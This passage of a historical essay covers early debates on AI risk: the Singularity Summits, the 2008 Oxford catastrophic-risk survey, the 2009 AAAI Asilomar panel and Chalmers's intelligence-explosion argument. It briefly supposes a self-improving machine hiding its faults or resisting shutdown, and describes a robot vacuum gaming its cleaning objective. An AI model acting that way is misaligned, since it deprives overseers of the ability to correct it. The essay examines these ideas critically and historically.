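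On the second day Kurzweil answered his critics. Joy had proposed giving up dangerous technologies. Kurzweil objected that people would lose the benefits, that only a totalitarian government could enforce the ban, and that the research would continue underground. He said the best way to give future machines good values was for people to have those values now. This was very different from what Yudkowsky and Omohundro had told the conference two years earlier, since a machine that does what its makers specified may ignore values they hold but never wrote down. In his post on the talk for The New Atlantis, Schulman complained that Kurzweil had picked easy objections and ignored the best critics. Schulman concluded from the audience's enthusiasm that people had come "for the man, not for the ideas".

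Under one of the posts, a reader commented that people at the Summit talked about the singularity the way some Christians talk about the Rapture, when they believe God will carry believers up to heaven. Schulman largely agreed, but said transhumanists wanted to bring it about "by their own hands, not by God's".

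## The Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, July 2008

AI was the subject of only one of the 21 talks at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. The other speakers covered nuclear war, terrorism, pandemics, asteroids, exploding stars, climate change and the collapse of societies, and most of them specialized in fields far from computing. The conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) place AI under "Unintended Consequences", next to nanotechnology and climate change. The Singularity Summits, by contrast, existed because of AI, even in the years when most speakers talked about something else.

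Bostrom organised the meeting through the FHI, together with Milan Ćirković, an astronomer from Belgrade. They wanted to bring together some of the contributors to a book they had just edited, according to *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (Hughes, 2008). Oxford University Press published the book, also called *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and the organisers launched it on the first evening. It has 26 contributors and a foreword by Martin Rees, the astronomer whose 50 per cent estimate Bostrom had quoted at the first Summit.

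Bostrom thought this might be the first conference to cover the whole range of global catastrophic risks. In an opening talk, which Ronald Bailey covered in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, he gave his reasons for combining them. He said that supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear wars could all cool the planet disastrously, that studying each risk raises similar problems of method, and that nobody can set sensible priorities without looking at all of them. At a workshop for policymakers the day after the conference, Bostrom added that food stockpiles would help after many different disasters (Tickell, 2008, *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*).

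The economist Robin Hanson told the conference that most of the expected harm from wars and earthquakes comes from the rare, extreme ones, and that sanctuaries might let a few survivors rebuild society. A sanctuary might work against a plague or a long winter, but it would be of little use against a hostile superintelligence that could look for the people inside.

### Yudkowsky's chapter and talk

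Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of the book, one on the mental errors that distort people's judgement of large risks and one on AI. In the second, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he argued that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. AI researchers had a reputation for making huge promises and failing to keep them, and he concluded that something about intelligence makes people think they know far more about it than they do. He thought the usual explanation, that AI is hard, was inadequate, because building a star out of hydrogen is also hard and astronomers have no reputation for promising to build stars and failing.

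Yudkowsky thought people who guessed what an AI would want all made the same mistake of imagining a human mind inside the machine. He said its makers could fail in two ways. They might aim at the wrong thing, so that even a machine that worked perfectly would do harm, or they might aim at the right thing but build a machine that did not do what they thought it did. He illustrated the second with a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed its tests but was useless in the field. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so it had learned to recognise the weather. He admitted the story might be apocryphal, but said failures of this kind were a real concern for people who built such networks.

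The chapter also explains why AI is an awkward subject for a book about risk. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from past strikes, and physicists can use well-tested theories to put an upper bound on the danger from an experiment, but nobody can do either for AI. Yudkowsky thought this made AI more worrying. He also thought a friendly superintelligence could help with every other danger in the book, which is why the title calls AI a "positive and negative factor".

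Yudkowsky's talk on the last morning covered some of the same topics, and Bailey summarised it in his Reason article *The End of Humanity*. Yudkowsky showed a diagram of all possible minds in which human minds were a small dot. He said an AI might think a million times faster than a person, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and could rewrite its own program. He told the audience not to expect a final battle or a place to hide, and said humanity could not learn from its mistakes because it would get only one chance to make a friendly AI. He thought computers were already powerful enough for AI and that no one could control their spread, so somebody would eventually build one. He did not think money or regulation offered an easy solution, and he asked for more mathematical research on friendliness, a recommendation Bailey called "somewhat self-serving".

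The chapter's warning about false confidence applies to some of these claims too. If people understand intelligence as poorly as Yudkowsky said, he had little basis for being sure that the computers of 2008 were powerful enough. The claim that there is only one chance depends on the machine improving itself very quickly. If a faulty machine improved slowly, people might notice the fault and switch the machine off, unless it had already learned to hide the fault or resist them.

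### What Bailey took away

Bailey sent three dispatches to *Reason* and disclosed that the FHI was paying his travel expenses without conditions. In *TEOTWAWKI!*, written before the opening, he called AI one of the "more exotic risks" and asked whether machines will think of us "as pets or pests". The next day he described a small audience for the keynote speaker, Sir Crispin Tickell, who worried mainly about overpopulation and dwindling resources. Bailey listed the biggest risks as nuclear war, engineered plagues and nanotechnology arms races, without mentioning AI.

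By his last dispatch, Bailey had changed the order of the dangers. Joseph Cirincione, who ran a foundation working on nuclear disarmament, had estimated that an all-out nuclear war would immediately kill between 105 and 230 million Americans and between 28 and 56 million Russians. Bailey reported that the speakers nevertheless did not regard nuclear war or nuclear terrorism as existential risks. They did think that self-improving AI and nanotechnology, the two dangers that sounded most like science fiction, could kill everybody.

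Bailey summed up the main threat as "malicious human ingenuity". That phrase covers terrorism and perhaps arms races, but not the well-intentioned mistakes that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared.

### The survey

During the conference, the organisers passed round an informal survey asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the FHI, and Bostrom.

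| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
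| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI is the only danger with the same median estimate for a billion deaths as for extinction. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction is a hundred times lower than for a billion deaths. The respondents seem to have thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, as Yudkowsky had argued, although medians don't show what any one person believed.

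The 5 per cent for AI also combines the chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2100 with the chance that it would then kill everyone, because nobody asked about the first separately. Someone who put these chances at 50 and 10 per cent would answer 5 per cent, and so would someone who put them at 10 and 50 per cent. They would disagree about how likely superintelligence was and how dangerous it would be, and both matter for policy.

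Sandberg and Bostrom said that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". One reason for caution is that they left out blank answers, though they suspected that some of these meant zero. For example, suppose five people answer 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and four others leave the question blank because they consider the danger absurd. The median is 5 per cent if the blanks are left out, but 1 per cent if they are counted as zeros. The report shows the individual answers as grey dots on a chart, but it doesn't give the number of respondents or blanks.

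They also named two biases. Unpacking bias is people's tendency to give a higher total estimate when a question splits a danger into named parts. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging something likely because examples come easily to mind, as they would at a conference about disasters. The questions also left out climate change and asteroids, which some respondents added themselves, so the survey can't show whether respondents feared AI more than climate change.

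Most participants knew about asteroids, weapons or disease rather than AI, and people who attend a conference on catastrophe probably take catastrophe more seriously than their colleagues do. This self-selection might have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event at Harvard put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at around 50 per cent before it began. AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent to a similar question in 2023, though the wording and date also differed.

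In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, a blog post published four days after the conference, Sandberg (2008) listed superintelligence among the participants' top concerns, along with biological weapons, nanotechnology weapons and disasters nobody had thought of yet. But he wrote that simply asking people for likelihoods invites bias and politics, and leads them to confuse probability with concern. The survey is very poor evidence of how likely AI is to kill anyone, though it is decent evidence that a group drawn mostly from other fields did not dismiss AI.

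### How later writers used the figures

The 19 per cent estimate continued to be cited. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) wrote that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the century were fairly typical among people who had examined the issue, and cited the survey in a footnote. He described it as an informal poll of "mainly academic experts" whose views might not be representative, but did not mention the biases or the missing answers. The same footnote cites the British government's Stern Review on climate change, which used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. That figure was an assumption made for an economic calculation, so it gives the survey little support.

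Scholars who used the survey's numbers often acknowledged their weaknesses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used the two pandemic medians as one of three ways to estimate the risk of extinction from biological weapons. They warned that the answers were probably "highly subjective and unreliable", and noted that nobody had tested beforehand how well the respondents could estimate probabilities. Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* still included the "grain of salt" warning in 2021, though it gave only the extinction figures in its table and described the respondents as experts.

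Popular writing could more easily leave out this caution. The forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* sought evidence for its writer's personal estimate of about 10 per cent. One source was a 2018 Vox article that referred to the survey and gave a "5 to 19 percent chance of complete human extinction" by 2100. The writer could not tell where the 5 came from, and found that the best support for the 10 per cent was an informal survey.

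People also compared the Oxford participants' 5 per cent estimate for AI with later results. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of people working on AI risk, pointed out that the Oxford estimate covered only extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, also reported a median of 5 per cent, but its question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

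Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed dozens of estimates of the chance of global disaster. They quoted the Oxford warning about bias but left out the sentence about missing answers. They added that people filling in a form at a conference may influence one another, which weakens the main reason for averaging their guesses. Every AI estimate they found relied on opinion. They also complained that researchers kept repeating poor estimates when better ones existed.

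### AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

The list put AI alongside risks that people already took seriously. Somebody who would never have attended a Singularity Summit could now find Yudkowsky's argument in the same Oxford University Press book as chapters on nuclear war and disease. The list also gave people outside the field a reason to compare AI with other causes. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, explains in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that when it began investigating global catastrophic risks, it considered AI worth a look because the stakes were high and the subject seemed to be getting little attention. Cambridge University's centre for existential risk, launched in 2012, also grouped AI with other risks of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a 2023 statement in which hundreds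 of prominent signatories called the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

Critics reply that listing risks together makes them look more alike than they are. By 2008, astronomers had found more than 80 per cent of the most dangerous asteroids that pass near the Earth, whereas the figure for AI came from a questionnaire filled in at a conference. Some of the critics were on the programme. Hughes repeated the comparison with religious movements that he had made at the 2007 Summit, and this time named the errors he saw in both: too much optimism, too much pessimism, fatalism and a belief in saviours. Steve Rayner, who directed the institute that co-sponsored the meeting, made a similar comparison with medieval sects and Melanesian cargo cults. The climate scientist Dave Frame noted that many informed people regretted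 talk of climate change as a threat to human existence, because it went so far beyond established knowledge. Beard and his co-authors also object to lists, because real catastrophes tend to combine several causes and studying the dangers one at a time can miss this.

Hughes and Rayner explain why people might believe in a catastrophe too readily, but a prediction can resemble a religious prophecy and still be right. The lack of evidence is a stronger objection, which Bostrom answered in 2013 by arguing that a risk can be hard to measure without being small.

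Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Sandberg gave the conference a more exact version of this point, using the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. A calculated risk is correct only if the calculation is sound, so the full probability has two parts:

Chance of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is sound) + (chance the argument is flawed × chance of disaster if it is flawed)

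Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. This is a good reason to distrust very small risk estimates. It doesn't show that the risk from AI is large, since there was no calculation for AI to correct, and it is no reason to prefer an estimate of 5 per cent to one of 0.5 per cent.

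Being discussed alongside accepted dangers did not yet bring AI much official attention. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the Oxford Martin School's online summary of the conference, lists about a dozen topics but not AI. Yudkowsky attended the policy workshop on 21 July, where civil servants described their plans for floods, terrorism and other emergencies over the next five years. The workshop produced six recommendations for the British government, on subjects including enriched uranium, biological weapons and better forecasting, but none mentioned AI.

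## The panel of AI researchers at Asilomar, 2009

AI researchers spoke at the Singularity Summits only as individuals. The field's first collective response to the futurists came from its main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 the association's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

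### Why Horvitz called the panel

In the terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, the organisers cited Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity, along with popular films about machines that escape control. They saw public anxiety about these ideas as a reason for scientists to think harder about them. They asked the panel to consider whether and when machines might match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to fears that people would lose control of them. They also asked whether researchers needed guidelines, and whether policies should limit what autonomous systems could do. The organisers promised a report on "the myths and potential realities" behind the anxieties.

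The panel had 25 members, counting the two chairs. They included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Andrew Ng, and Sebastian Thrun, who developed Google's driverless car. Nobody came from the Singularity Institute or the FHI. Wallach and Allen (2009), who had just published a book on how to build machines that behave morally, noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel also had no members from the small research community working on machine ethics.

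Horvitz and Selman divided the panel's 25 members into three subgroups. David McAllester, who ran a computer science institute in Chicago, led the subgroup on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led the one on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia University led the one on ethics and law. After several months of email and telephone calls, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI's group photograph shows 19 of the members.

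Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. That meeting led to guidelines for the research, and scientists often cite it as a model of a profession taking responsibility for its own work. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that they chose the site mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also because of its association with the 1975 meeting. They hoped to produce something as crisp and readable as the biologists' report.

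"However, the symbolism stops there", they added. The biologists had only recently learned to modify genes, events were moving fast, and scientists had halted some of the research until they could agree on how to proceed. AI had no comparable emergency, since its progress had been "relatively graceful" and researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The chairs did see reasons for more attention: companies were adopting AI faster, people relied more on automation, and software toolkits were making advanced methods available to developers outside the research community. They also mentioned growing public interest in radical outcomes. Some panellists thought non-experts felt an urgency that experts did not, and the chairs gave Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name as an example.

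### The interim report

The panel's chairs gave a public briefing on 15 July 2009 at IJCAI, a large international AI conference, in Pasadena. The programme notice, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists the briefing as one hour long. The interim report followed in August.

Most of the report concerns problems that existing technology might soon cause. Tambe's subgroup wanted more research on protecting privacy, and on machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to a person smoothly. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that studied its victims over long periods before acting. The panel knew of no such case but thought it wise to prepare for one. Waltz's subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake, for example in choosing a medical treatment or a military target. It also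 considered machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings.

McAllester's subgroup dealt with the futurists. Its members thought that the public, novelists and futurists concentrated on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked everything in between. After reviewing earlier writing on the subject, the panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, about a coming singularity, and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Three recommendations followed:

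- Panellists agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems behave, so as to reduce unexpected outcomes.
- Some panellists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of self-accelerating intelligence.
- The subgroup proposed outreach to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to nearer problems that people could act on.

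Verifying a system means showing that it will meet stated requirements in every situation the designers have allowed for, which is a much stronger guarantee than testing it in a few. Verification is useful but addresses only part of what worried Yudkowsky and Omohundro. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) later distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The robot could be proven to meet its requirement and still leave the floor dirty. The 2009 panel's phrase about minimising "unexpected outcomes" could cover such mistakes, but the chairs did not discuss them.

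The second and third recommendations are hard to reconcile. A sceptic can reasonably want more research on an event they consider unlikely, but the chairs wrote that technical work on the intelligence explosion would probably improve understanding of how likely it was. If researchers had yet to define the event or work out its likelihood, it was too early to tell the public that it was unlikely.

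An example with invented numbers shows why the definition matters. One panellist might see a one-in-a-thousand chance that a program rewrites itself into a superintelligence overnight. Another might see a one-in-two chance that AI tools speed up AI research over thirty years until machines do all of it. Both could sign a statement that radical outcomes are unlikely if the second did not count the slower change as radical, and readers could not tell that they disagreed.

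The report also gives no probabilities, and the chairs did not estimate when any disruptive advance might come. The second subgroup's original subject was the "nature and timing" of such advances, but by August its title was "Shorter-Term Challenges". A person could be sceptical of a "coming singularity" because they think an intelligence explosion is impossible or because they expect one in two hundred years, but only the first belief is grounds for telling people never to worry.

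The chairs also did not explain the "rationale" that they wanted scientists to share. The closest thing to one in the report is the remark about disappointing progress. Slow progress is decent evidence that human-level AI was not close in 2009, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once it was reached, because Good argued that progress would speed up when machines could do the designing.

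### The front page of The New York Times

Most people who heard of the panel learned of it from John Markoff's front-page article in *The New York Times* on Sunday 26 July 2009, eleven days after the briefing and before the interim report. The headline was "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", but the panel's members generally doubted that machines would escape control and worried more about what people might do with them.

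The article was more restrained than its headline. According to the excerpts in *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), a blog post written the day before the printed edition, Markoff reported that the scientists had paid particular attention to criminals who might exploit AI, and had also discussed threats to jobs. He quoted Mitchell, who had gone to the meeting thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions". Mitchell said the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, and the only subject he named was not superintelligence but the "vast amounts of data" that organisations collect about people's lives.

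The blogger first concluded that the panel had looked at near-term problems rather than superhuman AI, and that the conference did not sound very interesting. Two weeks later he read the terms of reference and found them more ambitious than the article had suggested. "They're taking this seriously", he wrote. The headline had exaggerated the scientists' fear of superintelligence, but the article led him to underestimate how much the panel had been asked to think about it.

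Markoff also gave a short history of the idea, from Good to Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil. The blogger assumed Markoff had found Good in Wikipedia, but Markoff replied in the comments that he had learned of Good from Horvitz, the president of AAAI. While explaining a panel that doubted Good's intelligence explosion, Horvitz had helped bring the idea to a very large readership.

Other writers mostly reacted to the headline. Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* inferred an "ominous, cautious tone" at the meeting. It also quoted the investor Chris Dixon, who said the AI researchers he knew were embarrassed by their lack of progress rather than worried about making too much. Dixon was objecting to the article, but his description fits what Horvitz and Selman wrote a few weeks later. In *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) thought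 the article read a bit like bad science fiction, but noted that the panel included "many reasonable AI folks", a few of whom he knew well.

### Requests for the reasons

That November, Robin Hanson challenged Yudkowsky in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a thread on the online forum where Yudkowsky did much of his writing. Hanson asked why most academic experts who had considered Yudkowsky's main arguments did not accept them. Yudkowsky replied that he knew of hardly any who had considered them. Hanson suggested that some members of the AAAI panel must have done so, and quoted the chairs as saying they had reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion.

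Yudkowsky answered that he could not see "any arguments listed". He respected Horvitz, but suspected that the panellists had exchanged quick impressions and moved on, because academics gain no status by getting a silly-sounding question right. He wanted them to break the problem into parts, as he thought David Chalmers had done at that year's Summit, and say which part they rejected.

Hanson thought this let Yudkowsky off too easily. He argued that when distinguished people in a related field disagree with you, their disagreement is some evidence against your view, even if they have not explained their reasoning. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had not written a compact version of his case for the standard journals or asked any of the panellists for their reasons. Both complaints seem fair. The report gave readers almost nothing to evaluate, but a short summary of a two-day meeting is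 poor evidence that nobody there had an argument. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had not looked closely at the panel's work.

One reader of the report emailed McAllester, whose subgroup had proposed the outreach, to ask whether anyone had made progress in sharing the rationale. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought an "AI chain reaction in the next few decades should not be dismissed". He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

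McAllester held this view before the report came out. In July 2009 he told Fortnow that he expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. Second, the chain reaction of self-improvement would begin. He would not commit to a date, but said computers might surpass human thought within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. Fortnow disagreed because he believed people reason in ways no computer ever can.

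Horvitz said in an interview that expecting an automated receptionist to turn into something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 by itself. But when asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had "mixed feelings". The phrase "overall skepticism" therefore covered a range of opinion, including that of the leader of the relevant subgroup. Nobody published a vote, so the phrase may still describe the majority correctly.

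Bill Hibbard, who had complained in 2006 that no speaker at the first Summit would argue for regulation, gave a different sort of reply. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) grouped the panel with Kurzweil and the technology writer Jaron Lanier as people trying to soothe the public. He granted that humans might keep control of the machines, but asked which humans would have it. Machines that faithfully served their owners could still put most people out of work or give a dictator an irresistible army. If people could buy greater intelligence, and greater intelligence made them richer, the poor would never catch up. Reassurance about loss of control doesn't address these dangers, although the panel's other two subgroups had touched on some of them, including the misuse of AI by governments.

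### From the panel to Stanford

No final report seems to have appeared. The chairs called their August 2009 document an interim report and said a final version would follow. They said the same in 2012, when a book of essays on the singularity reprinted it. As of 2026, AAAI's page on the panel offers only the interim report, the slides from Pasadena and a link to the *Times* article.

The 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* included two short responses. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the report reflected disappointment, because without a breakthrough people in the field had come to think of AI in narrow terms. He thought a breakthrough might come fairly soon, and gave deep learning, which processes information through many layers, as an example of a promising method inspired by the brain. Deep learning was behind most of the field's progress over the next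 decade. Arel also warned that simply dismissing the more extreme possibilities might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's response was friendlier. He agreed with the panel about improving collaboration between people and machines, which he considered the most important way to secure a good outcome, and he saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity.

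Researchers also began to invite outsiders. In August 2013 the international conference that had hosted the Pasadena briefing held a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?", chaired by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, recalled the discussion in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* as "intense but cordial". Participants also included Thrun, who had been a member of the Asilomar panel, Henry Kautz, a recent president of AAAI, and Anders Sandberg of the FHI. Selman later said that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds in the five years after Asilomar.

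Horvitz had concluded that one panel could not settle the questions it had raised. Early in 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to colleagues at Stanford University, which he thought would be a stable home for it, and they accepted in June. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the programme's origin to the AAAI panel. A standing committee with changing members would appoint a new group of experts every five years to assess how AI was affecting society, and Stanford would keep a public archive of their reports. Later groups could then check what earlier ones had expected, which is hard to do with a single report that contains no dates or probabilities.

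Loss of control was one of 18 topics that Horvitz suggested. In 2009 the panel had proposed telling people that such an outcome was unlikely, but Horvitz now asked whether it was possible, how it might happen, and what research would help prevent it. He thought that studies might calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or might find ways to make them less likely. He also kept the older concern, asking under the heading of outreach whether premature fears might slow or stop valuable research. He expected delays in putting useful AI to work, in hospitals for example, to keep doing more harm than the dangers that worried other people.

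Russell and his co-authors called their 2015 research agenda a natural continuation of the AAAI panel's efforts. They quoted the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research, but left out the proposal to reassure the public.

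## David Chalmers's 2009 talk and the philosophers' debate

In October 2009, David Chalmers, a philosopher then at the Australian National University, gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in New York. He was already one of the best-known philosophers of mind, famous for the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes in the brain come with any experience at all. The next month, Yudkowsky complained that the Asilomar panel had listed no arguments, and he pointed to Chalmers's talk as a better way to proceed.

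Chalmers did not belong to the Singularity Institute, but he had first thought about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory. Hofstadter would later speak as a sceptic at the first Summit. Like many people, Chalmers felt he had invented the idea himself. He argued for it on Australian television in 1996 and found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website a year later. The invitation to New York spurred him to work on the idea further, and in 2010 he published the result, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

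### From the stage to the journal

MIRI lists the talk as "Simulation and the singularity". Stuart Fox, who covered the Summit for *Popular Science*, reported that Chalmers wanted to evolve AI by filling a simulated world with programs and selecting the most intelligent. The world had to be "leak-proof" so that the programs could not learn about humans too early and escape. Once the programs were as intelligent as humans, they would build more intelligent successors inside the simulation, unless the first one to surpass humans foresaw that this was a bad idea. People would then have to join with the machines, live beside them as inferiors or switch them off. Chalmers preferred joining them, by replacing a person's neurons one at a time with digital equivalents while the person stayed awake.

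Chalmers later discussed the subject at several universities and at the West Point military academy. The Oxford Martin School advertised a lecture for 10 May 2010 under the same title as the paper. He said that most of his themes were old, but that people had discussed them mainly on internet forums and in popular books. He wanted to give them a firmer basis and bring them to philosophers and scientists, whose resistance he called "a shame".

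The journal then invited commentaries and printed 26 of them in 2012. Chalmers answered in a second paper, *The Singularity*, subtitled "A Reply".

### The argument in four lines

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

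1. People will build AI before long, unless a defeater prevents it.
2. If there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater prevents it.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he was claiming much less than Kurzweil or Vinge. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. He believed researchers lacked the right software rather than fast enough hardware, and he gave little weight to forecasts based on computing power.

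A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others concern motives: people might decide not to build AI+, governments might ban it, or the first AI+ might see no advantage in creating a successor. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

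With this qualification, the conclusion is compatible with a future in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence. It still has some content, because the impossibility of superintelligence does not count as a defeater. Anyone who believes superintelligence is impossible has to deny one of the premises.

### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain seems to be a machine like every other organ, so if people can simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will be an AI. Critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose hold that no computer could do what a brain does. Chalmers replied that the machine need not be an ordinary computer, since engineers could build whatever unusual physical processes the brain relies on into an artificial system. Searle had argued that a simulated brain would understand nothing.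 Chalmers set this objection aside by judging intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine that produced superintelligent answers would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do the same much faster.

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Nick Bostrom found a serious weakness in this evolutionary argument. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion billion. Anyone who wonders how hard it was for intelligence to evolve would still live on one of those planets, so its evolution here does not show that it was easy. This selection effect does not explain away other evidence, such as the separate evolution of fairly intelligent animals like octopuses. But Chalmers accepted that the objection and the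 complexity of evolution both raised real doubts about the argument, and he gave it a secondary role. The objection changed his view more than any other reply did, and it came from two people who were sympathetic to his conclusion.

The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could copy something as complex as a brain in the time Chalmers allowed. Chalmers had allowed one century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another for whatever else mattered in the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued that designing a mind greater than ours would require complete knowledge of our own. Chalmers answered that engineers could copy a brain before they understood it, and that machine learning or artificial evolution might take a quite different route from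 the human one.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible because, he noted, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. A computer program is usually extendible, since programmers can nearly always improve it, and so is a learning algorithm.

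Copying a brain is more like reproduction in this respect. Beyond a certain point, making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Fox wrote that Chalmers had rejected brain emulation as the path to superintelligence, and this seems to be what he meant. It leaves a gap in the argument, which widened in 2012, when Chalmers came to rely mainly on emulation to show that people can reach human-level AI. Emulation does not by itself lead any further. He had proposed to fill the gap by using the copies as researchers. They could run on faster hardware or in large groups, and people could experiment on them, until someone found an extendible method. This is a plausible prediction about research, but having the copies does not guarantee that anyone would find such a method.

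### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supported the third premise with Good's reasoning, which he broke into parts. He started with the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator and called the difference between them one step. If every machine can create another that is at least one step more intelligent than itself, and enough steps add up to superintelligence, then superintelligence will follow unless a defeater prevents it. The argument depends on each machine being able to do this, which rests on an assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

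He also described how it might fail. A 10 per cent increase in one generation might lead to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this case with steady gains of 10 per cent and with a case in between. Ability starts at 1 in all three.

| Gain in successive generations | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 50 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 1.61 | 2.59 | 117 | No limit |
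| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.56 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (each gain half the last) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never above about 1.21 |

The lower two rows are identical for the first two generations, so an observer who had seen only those generations could not tell whether ability would level off. Diminishing returns can also rule out an explosion without setting any limit. In the middle row, ability keeps growing but would need more than 10¹⁹ generations to reach a hundred times its starting value.

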